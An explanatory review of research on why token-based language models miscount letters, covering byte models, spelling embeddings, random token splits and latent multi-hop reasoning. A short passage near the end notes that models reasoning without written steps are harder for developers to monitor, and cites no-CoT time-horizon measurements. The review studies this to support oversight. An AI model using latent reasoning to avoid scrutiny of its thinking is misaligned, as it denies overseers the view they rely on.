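GPT-4o learned to count r's correctly from only a few thousand examples. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți et al., 2025) explains why such a model hadn't already learned this from the enormous amount of text in its original training. People rarely write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. The paper compares this to common-sense facts, which people also leave out because they are obvious.

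They express the idea as mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If $X$ is the text around a word and $C$ is the word's spelling, then

$$I(X;C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}\right]$$

Cosma and colleagues argue that, for a model trained on tokens, the surrounding text reveals almost nothing about a word's spelling.

That can't be literally true, because in their setup a word and its spelling determine each other, so the surrounding text gives exactly as much information about one as about the other. After "a bowl of cream and", you can make a decent guess at "strawberries", which gives you all its letters. Language models work because the information that the surrounding text gives about a word is far from zero.

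The argument does hold for a slightly different quantity, the amount that text reveals about the link between a token's number and its letters. Someone who saw only token numbers could learn to predict number 15717 well without finding out that it stands for "berry". Sato and Sasano's experiments with scrambled text suggest that text contains weak clues to this link.

To study how models learn the link, Cosma and colleagues built an artificial language whose words were random strings of 4, 6 or 8 letters, each a single token. The vocabulary ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. They then trained small models on 19 tasks, none of which involved counting, using sentences of 16 words. Seven tasks involved only whole words, such as reversing their order, and the other 12 required working with letters. For example, removing every "r" from "Strawberries are red and sweet" gives "Stawbeies ae ed and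 sweet". A changed word is no longer in the vocabulary, so the model has to write it letter by letter.

Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed at zero for much of training and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer.

Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring, because an answer counted only if the whole sentence was right. A sentence of 16 four-letter words has 64 letters. If a model gets each letter right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about 0.1% of sentences correctly. At 99% per letter, it completes 53%. Steady progress on letters can look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point to earlier work in which less strict measures had turning points at the same stages of training. The scoring also wouldn't explain why a larger vocabulary delays the rise.

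Their explanation for the delay comes from percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join up into one connected network once there are enough of them. Imagine all the tokens on one side and all the letters on the other. Whenever the model learns that a certain token contains a "k", it adds a link between the two. With few links, the model knows only isolated facts. Beyond a threshold the network becomes connected, and the model begins to succeed on sentences it hasn't seen. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ words with $K$ letters each, the theory puts the threshold at a training time proportional to

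$$\sqrt{|V| \cdot K}$$

When the researchers rescaled training time by this amount, the curves for different vocabularies lined up. Doubling the vocabulary should then delay the rise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The next table allows a rough check by giving the training step at which the letter skills emerged for four-letter words. In the last column, the model also had access to the letters.

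| Vocabulary | Parameters | Tokens only | Tokens and letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

When the models received only tokens, doubling the vocabulary delayed learning in the two larger models by factors of 1.44 and 1.36. These are close to the factor of about 1.41 expected if learning time grows with the square root of vocabulary size. The results are weaker support for the explanation based on a network that suddenly connects, since other mechanisms could produce a similar delay.

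The models in the last column had an extra part with about a million parameters. It reads the letters of every token received so far, and each layer of the main model can use the result. The main model still reads and writes ordinary tokens. With the extra part, the smallest model learned the letter tasks about as fast as a model 15 times its size did without it. Two of the three models still took longer with the larger vocabulary, so Cosma and colleagues' claim that the extra part stops vocabulary size from mattering for letter tasks holds only for the third, which has 45 million parameters.

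In further tests on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the small standard model never learned the letter tasks, while the one with access to letters did.

A model with access to the letters still has to learn how to use them. Access made learning much faster, but even then the smallest model needed 77,000 steps of direct training.

### Letters built into the embedding

Rabe and colleagues supplied the letters without any practice. They added a token's spelling to its embedding and then trained the model on ordinary web text. If $b_1, \dots, b_{16}$ are the first 16 bytes of token $t$ (for English, its letters) and $B$ is a new table with one learned list of numbers per byte, the embedding becomes

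$$E'[t] = \frac{1}{2}\left(E[t] + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\,B[b_i]\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ keeps the two parts at about the same average size. The rotation $R_i$ depends on the letter's place in the token, so that "tea" and "eat" have different sums.

The rotation noticeably affects only the first 64 to 128 numbers in each list. The largest model's lists have 1,536 numbers, so for most of them the sum is simply

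$$\sum_i B[b_i] = \sum_c N(t,c)\,B[c]$$

where $N(t,c)$ is the number of times $c$ occurs in the token. In other words, the embedding of " strawberry" contains the list for "r" three times. The answer to a letter-counting question is already there in the input, and the model only has to read it.

The researchers compared two models, each with 918 million parameters, that had seen the same text in the same order. The prompts contained three worked examples, and the words had 4 to 10 letters. These are the percentages of correct answers:

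| Question | Ordinary embeddings | Embeddings with spelling |
|---|---|---|
| How often a letter occurs | 12.6 | 27.4 |
| Which letter stands at a given place | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| The word in reverse | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Counting improved the most, as we would expect because a count is a sum, but the model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong. Unless the test favoured repeated letters, giving the same answer every time, either "0" or "1", would have done much better than either model.

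The score for letter positions is no more impressive. Picking a random letter from the word would give the right answer about 16% of the time if word lengths from 4 to 10 letters were equally common. So the model may have learned from the new embeddings which letters a word contains, but perhaps not where they are.

When asked to reverse a word, both models wrote it forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues call this the forward spelling, but a model can produce "wheat" by copying a token, which requires no information about the letters in it.

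These were very small models with little training by current standards, and both solved under 2% of the problems in a test of school mathematics. A larger model might make better use of the same embeddings. Still, the experiment is good evidence that missing letters are not the whole problem. This model had access to the letters, but ordinary text had provided little training in how to count them.

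The spelling also helped the model predict ordinary text, but most of this improvement didn't depend on having the right spelling. When the researchers gave each token the spelling of a different, randomly chosen token, the model kept about three quarters of the improvement. They don't report how well it counted letters with the wrong spellings, which would have shown whether the gain in counting came from the letters themselves.

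### Random splits during training

A gentler way to reveal the letters is to vary how the text is cut into tokens. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) do this in *StochasTok*. Their method adds a step after the normal tokenizer:

1. Split the text into tokens as usual.
2. Pick one of the tokens at random.
3. If two other tokens in the vocabulary join up to make it, replace it with such a pair. "Example" might become "exam" and "ple".
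4. Repeat this for a fixed share of the number of tokens, normally 10%.

A later round can split the pieces again, so the model's input sometimes includes single letters. During training, the same word appears in many forms, far more often than it would from people's misspellings and hyphenation alone. The vocabulary doesn't change, so the extra step can be switched off after training.

Sims and colleagues trained models of 50 million parameters on web text, some with random splits and some without. They then fine-tuned all of them in the same way, with normal tokens, on 10,000 multiple-choice questions about letters. One was "Which word has the most letter 'n's?", with the options "reason", "step", "continent" and "their". Others were about which word contains, starts with or ends with certain letters, or is longest or shortest.

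The models trained with random splits quickly became almost perfect at these questions, while those trained with normal tokens did not, despite having the same practice. The pattern was the same on multiple-choice versions of eight tasks from CUTE, including spelling and letter presence. It also held for a larger model of 275 million parameters on the first set of questions.

So practice alone was not enough for these small models either. They needed some information about the letters in their tokens before they could learn to answer questions about those letters. This fits GPT-4o's quick success after fine-tuning, because a model of that size has probably learned most spellings already and needs only practice.

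The training and test questions used the same 1,000 common words, so the scores don't show how well the skill extends to new words. The researchers did test whether it transfers across string lengths. They trained models on questions about strings of letters either shorter or longer than half the answer's length, then tested them on the other group. The models trained with random splits still did almost perfectly, while the others got noticeably worse.

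The method also works on models that have already been trained. GPT-2 got much better at learning the questions after 7,000 further training steps with random splits. The same number of steps with normal tokens made no difference.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes receives every letter separately. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained matching pairs of models for *Byte Language Models*, one reading bytes and the other tokens, then fine-tuned both on a mixture that included tasks like those in CUTE. With 200 million parameters, the byte model scored 99.2% on CUTE and the token model 69.9%. With 3 billion, the scores were 99.9% and 80.8%, so the smallest byte model far outscored a token model 15 times its size.

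The byte models had other advantages. They do several times as much computation on the same text, and their training recipe included extra components. But such a large gap after the same kind of practice is the best evidence so far that tokens make these skills much harder to learn.

Reading bytes helps surprisingly little without practice. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter token model from the Allen Institute for AI, into a byte model called *Bolmo*. They compared it with three byte models that other teams had trained from scratch. They also trained the original Olmo 3 further on the same data as Bolmo, to separate the effect of the data from that of the bytes. Each score is the average percentage across all tasks in a test, including tasks about whole words.

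| Model | Input | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaByte | bytes | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| BLT | bytes | 52.3 | 46.3 |
| TFree-Hat | bytes | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 | tokens | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3, trained further | tokens | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo | bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 |

All three older byte models did worse than the original Olmo 3, which has no direct access to the letters inside its tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect this is because Olmo 3 was trained on more text.

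Bolmo did much better than Olmo 3, but most of its lead came from the training data. About 0.04% of the mix, or 75 million tokens, was CUTE-style exercises in spelling words out, reversing them, and swapping, deleting or replacing letters. Training Olmo 3, which uses tokens, on the same mix raised its CUTE score by 16 points, and Bolmo scored only 5.7 points higher than that. The researchers found that without the exercises, their byte models didn't pick up these skills from the short training.

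The exercises used none of the test's words, so the practice carried over to new ones. It also carried over to other languages, since scores rose on the multilingual benchmark EXECUTE even though all the exercises were in English.

But Bolmo's results don't isolate the effect of reading letters. To save computation, it combines bytes into groups about the size of tokens before the main part of the model processes them, and BLT does something similar. The models that Wang and colleagues trained have no such grouping. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) compared several designs with 24 layers and found that letter skills generally improved when more of the layers worked on individual characters. This may partly explain why Bolmo is still far from 99%. But EvaByte, which also doesn't group its input, had the lowest CUTE score in the table. As far as we know, it had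 no special training on letter tasks.

### Does better spelling bring better answers?

Most of these studies report averages over many tasks, which can hide a gap between spelling and other skills. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), which introduced BLT, reports that the model scored 99.9% on CUTE's two spelling tasks. When Minixhofer and colleagues ran BLT on the whole test, it averaged 52.3%, so its excellent spelling did not extend to the other tasks.

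Two studies report separate scores for spelling and letter presence, with both token and byte input. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared AU-Net 2, a byte model, with a similar token model. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to bytes and tested it without written reasoning. Both studies used the CUTE benchmark, where guessing scores 50% on the two yes-or-no tasks.

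| Model | Input | Spells the word | Says whether a letter is in a word | Says whether a word is in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model for AU-Net 2 | tokens | 91.5 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| AU-Net 2 | bytes | 97.3 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | tokens | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, converted | bytes | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.8 |

AU-Net 2 spelled better than the token model but was worse at telling whether a word contained a given letter. Its score on the letter-presence questions, corrected for guessing, was about 20%, compared with 33% for the token model. AU-Net 2 did just as badly when asked whether a sentence contained a given word, so it seems to have had trouble with yes-or-no questions in general, which better spelling can't make up for.

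Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, answered every question about words in sentences correctly and spelled every word, yet it got 65 of 400 letter-presence questions wrong. This is one of the clearest cases of the gap in a recent model. Larni and colleagues found much better scores for the slightly older Qwen3.6-27B, but they used different words and prompts, so the two results don't show that the newer model is worse.

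After the conversion, the model's errors on questions about letters fell from 65 to 24. Its spelling was already perfect, so the improvement didn't come from better spelling.

The improvement may not have come from the bytes. The conversion involved a lot of further training, including on dictionary entries, and the researchers didn't give the token model the same training. When Olmo 3 was tested with that kind of comparison, the further training accounted for most of the gain, though the training data in that case included exercises with letters.

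Switching to bytes also left many errors. The converted model added letters to words correctly only 44.2% of the time, up from 21.2%. On Chinese text, it scored between 25% and 37% on tasks such as counting characters and finding the character at a given position, compared with 6% to 23% for the original.

However, the converted model wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed and lost some information about the characters. Its score for picking out characters that sound alike fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. Letting the original model reason in writing brought most of the benefit without a conversion, raising its average on CUTE from 75.2% to 89.4%. The byte model reached 91.2% with reasoning.

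Spelling and judging which letters a word contains don't seem to improve together automatically. A model apparently needs some training in using letters for tasks other than spelling, but not on every word, and perhaps not on every letter. How far training on one type of question helps with another is much less clear, because Conde and colleagues tested only counting, and the other studies that trained models on letter tasks mostly combined several tasks.

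None of these studies ran a direct test, which would be to take a model that spells imperfectly, train it on spelling alone, and ask it letter-presence questions before and after. If its answers improved along with its spelling, the model had not known all the letters in the words. If only its spelling improved, even a model that spells perfectly would have to learn separately to say whether a word contains a given letter.

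## Does other stored knowledge go unused in the same way?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) taught small models the birth dates of invented people, gave some of the models extra practice in stating these facts, and then asked questions that required using them. The extra practice made almost no difference to the answers. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with spelling, training a model on spelling alone and then checking its answers about letters.

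### Facts that a model can state but not use

The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, so the models could not have learned the answers anywhere else. Each biography gave six facts, including a birth date and a subject of study. The main model had 12 layers and was trained on five differently worded versions of each biography, with the sentences in random order. When asked directly, it could state nearly all the birth dates and 98% of the subjects of study.

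The harder questions needed one more step, such as working out whether a person's birth month is even-numbered (October, the tenth month, is). The researchers gave each of the 100 subjects of study a made-up score from 0 to 99, then asked which of two people had the higher-scoring subject, or how far apart the scores were. They trained the model on questions about one group of people and tested it on questions about others.

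In one version, the practice examples contained only the answers. In a mixed version, half of the examples stated the relevant fact before the answer, and the researchers tested the model both with and without the fact stated first. The scores are percentages.

| Question | People in practice set | Guessing | Answer-only practice | Mixed practice, immediate answer | Mixed practice, fact written first |
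|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 94.2 |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Is one birth month later than another? | 50,000 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Does one subject score higher than another? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| How far apart are the two subjects' scores? | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

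Writing the fact first removed most of the errors, just as spelling a word out often helps with its letters. The remaining errors came mainly from writing the wrong fact. After mixed practice with 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly and got half of the other answers right by luck, it would score

$$0.910 + (1 - 0.910) \times 0.5 = 0.955$$

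which is close to its actual 94.2%.

The results for subjects are the most striking. The model must have learned the invented scores, because it compared subjects almost perfectly once their names were in the text. Without the names in the text, it did little better than guessing, although it could have stated nearly all of the names.

Extra practice in stating facts raised the score for even months only from 75.9% to 76.4%. If letters work the same way, more spelling practice alone would do little to improve answers about which letters a word contains.

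In a result that resembles spelling more closely, models that could give a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", sometimes failed when asked for only the year. The month and day help the model produce the year, much as the letters "t o" help it produce the "k" in "token".

But letters hidden inside tokens can't explain these failures. Each month was a single token, and the model needed only one fact about it, whereas a letter-counting question can require ten letters at once. A model can therefore fail to use something it knows even when tokenization hides nothing relevant.

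Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on real people from Wikipedia. It could state their birth dates 99% of the time, but when it compared two dates without writing them down, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born from 1900 to 1950 and 52.3% for those born from 1900 to 1910. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had seen fewer examples from the earlier period. The dates in that group are also closer together, so a rough idea of when someone lived helps less.

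### Combining two facts

Other questions require two facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models answer both single-fact questions correctly but get the combined question wrong, which it called the compositionality gap. Larger GPT-3 models recalled more single facts, but their gap was no smaller. The gap narrowed when models wrote out their reasoning. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the gap in newer models too.

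We can apply the same measure to letters. In *EXECUTE*, Gemma 2 9B misspelled 0.7% of English words and got 32.0% of letter-presence questions wrong. If both tasks used the same words, the model got at least 31.3% of the questions wrong despite spelling the word correctly. That share would be higher if we counted lucky guesses as wrong.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each step of two-step questions inside models to find out where the process fails. They tested whether a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" made a model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall then improved its use of what it knew about him. They found strong evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

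Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a stricter test with invented facts. For example, they trained models on the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models were trained on such questions about 450 sets of facts and tested on 243 others. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, could recall the individual facts and answered well when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

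Storing facts in the wrong order probably doesn't explain the failure on its own. If a model looks up Russ's spouse in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one, it retrieves Hay's name too late to use the second fact. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the two kinds of fact into layers in the right order, and the model still failed.

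The models did much better at combining two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, for instance, they could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The researchers warn that artificial experiments can produce failures that don't reflect what models can normally do, which is also a reason for caution about the invented biographies.

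*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a small 8-layer model trained from scratch. The model's lower layers correctly identified the link between two facts, which in the earlier example would be Hay. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but training on single facts had taught them only to output answers that the lower layers had already found. The model succeeded when the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training, and otherwise stayed near chance.

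This could also happen with letters. When LLaMA3-8B spells, the next letter becomes readable about halfway through its layers, so the later layers may mainly learn to output that letter and get little training in comparing it with a letter in a question. Nobody has tested this explanation on letters, and Acharya and colleagues' probes suggest that models do at least some of the comparison.

### Two-step questions in newer models

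Language models have become much better at combining stored facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions from real facts unlikely to appear together in training text, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Anthropic's Opus 4 answered 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so there is a small possibility that its scores include hidden written reasoning.

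*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its older GPT-5.6 Sol. Several of the questions depended on letters in words that weren't in the prompt. In one, the models had to find an inventor with an airport named after them, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani lengthened this question by starting further back in the chain of facts. The models had to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

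| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, the city the airport serves | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube, which flows through Belgrade | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62 | 4 |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20 | 0 |

Astra can evidently work out the length of a surname that isn't in the text and use that length in a further step, unless it has memorized this surname's length. In another question, it had to match the first three letters of a physicist's first name with those of a grain that the question described but didn't name, and it was right every time. Sol always got the shorter version wrong, so the answer wasn't easy to guess.

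The questions are few and hand-written, and the table comes from those Subramani found most instructive. But Astra did no worse than Sol on any of the 24 questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* also reports perfect scores for Astra on a test of chained lookups with up to ten steps, where GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

Smaller models can still fail at very simple combinations. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them three people's birth years, along with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models had to give Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best models scored about 50%, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the researcher added 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models were trained only to predict text, whereas the models that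 combined facts from a prompt in Balesni and colleagues' tests had further training.

Researchers study this partly because developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and they can see less when the model can work out more without writing. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long people need for tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. The human time needed had doubled about once a year since 2019 and reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5.

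### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse resembles the letter problem but differs in an important way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't go from B to A. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, they taught models facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

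*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) recommends testing only reversals that follow from the original fact, since "Daphne is a director" doesn't imply that any given director is Daphne. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies provide many valid reversals. Even when they gave a model all six facts about a person and asked only for the first name, it almost always failed. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness with *Pride and Prejudice*, giving the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

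A model that can spell a word can write out its letters and then use them to answer questions about the word. In the reversal curse, the model can't start by writing down the missing name, because finding that name is the task. Writing helps there only if it gives the model another way to find the answer. For example, GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number.

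Models also have much less trouble going from letters to words than the reversal curse might suggest. Xu and Ma's models understood film reviews with every word split into letters. The closest parallel is probably recalling part of a sequence out of order, such as a word's fifth letter or the year in a birth date.

Different training can largely remove the reversal curse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% when asked for the name that matched a description, whereas Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both forward and reverse order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

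But a model that succeeds in both directions may not have learned a single fact that it can use either way. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that to succeed in both directions, models needed training in which they had to predict the missing name. Their measurements suggest that the models stored each direction separately. Spelling a word and judging its letters might similarly depend on separate training, even though a person would use the same knowledge for both.

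### Producing what one cannot judge

Some researchers see failures like these as evidence that models don't understand what they produce. West and colleagues, for example, argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that people usually have to understand something before they can produce it well, but models may not. They tested this with text and images by comparing what models could generate with how well the models could choose between answers or answer questions about generated content. The results supported the idea overall but varied between tasks and between text and images.

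Letters fit this pattern, since Gemma 2 9B spells words much better than it judges which letters they contain. But a gap between production and judgement doesn't have to come from a lack of understanding. The judging task may be harder, as Hu and Frank's objection to West and colleagues' tests suggests. That is also true of letters when a model has to judge them in one forward pass.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) test whether models can apply concepts they explain correctly. They first ask questions that would show understanding in a person, such as asking for a definition, and then ask the models to use the concept. They call it potemkin understanding when a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it in a way that fits the explanation. They conclude that good answers to such questions can't show that a model understands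 a concept, even if they would be good evidence that a person does.

That warning applies to spelling. We can safely assume that a child who spells "hello" correctly knows it has no "a", but we can't assume the same about a language model.

A wrong answer may not show which concept, if any, a model is missing. Suppose a model defines "palindrome" correctly but says that "level" isn't one. It may not understand palindromes, or it may understand them but fail to compare the letters. Having the model spell the word out first can help distinguish these explanations. If it then answers correctly, the problem was probably access to the letters. If it still fails, a poor grasp of the concept becomes more likely, though the model could also have made an error while comparing the letters.

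### Three meanings of "stored"

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "knowledge." Saying that a model knows something can mean that a probe can read the information from its hidden states, that the model can produce it on request, or that the model can use it in any task that needs it. The last is closest to what we usually mean when we say that a person knows something.

A model that can produce a piece of information can't always use it for other tasks, as the birth-month example shows. *KALE* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on questions and answers still got some questions wrong although they had the relevant knowledge.

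Datta and colleagues' probes for letter counts suggest that a model may be unable to produce information that a probe can read from it. Conversely, the model Amber could produce first letters that a probe had trouble finding in its embeddings.

Whether a model can produce a fact also depends on the request. When Allen-Zhu and Li's models had seen only one version of each biography, with its sentences always in the same order, they answered 9.7% of direct questions about people outside the practice set. Seeing five reworded and shuffled versions raised this to 96.6%. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), an earlier part of the same research series, likewise found that models were much better at extracting facts from memory if their training text had presented those facts in more varied ways.

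Language models can spell common English words on request, and a probe can partly recover the letters, but whether a model can use them depends on the task. In *EXECUTE*, for example, Qwen 2.5 32B was good at answering whether a word contains a given letter but bad at inserting letters. Saying that this model "knows" or "doesn't know" a word's letters omits the task and whether the model may write the letters down first.

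### A missing concept or too little computation?

When the letters were separated, counting them in writing made GPT-4o mini far more accurate, and Gemma 2 9B had no trouble with the same kind of question about words in sentences. Writing out the letters shouldn't help much if models lacked the concepts of containing or counting. The "hello" transcript is better evidence of missing understanding, though the model's initial "yes" may have caused its wrong conclusion.

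*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, provides more evidence that the problem lies in what a model can compute in one forward pass. They trained small models to answer questions with two, three or four steps immediately. As the number of steps increased, the number of layers the models needed grew linearly and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

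Greenblatt's experiments also support this view. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after a question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%, and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The numbers gave the model more positions at which to compute, but no facts about the answer and no extra layers. They therefore can't have removed a strict limit on how many steps the layers could perform in sequence.

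A shortage of layers can't explain all the failures either. The same 12-layer model identified even months with 75.9% accuracy after answer-only practice with 10,000 people and 95.3% after practice with 50,000. Fine-tuning also removed most of GPT-4o's errors in counting r's without, as far as we know, adding any layers. Both models had enough layers before the extra training but had not yet learned to use them for the task.

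Changing how a model uses its layers can also help. Zhang and colleagues made their small model run the same layers twice, so that the upper half could look up facts the same way the lower half did. The looped model could combine facts that the ordinary model couldn't. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) instead trained a model's internal states to represent intermediate steps, and the model's accuracy on two-step questions came close to that of written reasoning.

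Subramani suspects that looping also explains much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement, since a second run through the layers would give the model another chance to recall a fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, an explanation Subramani finds too vague. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* describes some accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours. Comparing Astra with Sol can't separate the effect of looping from the effects of their differences in size and training.
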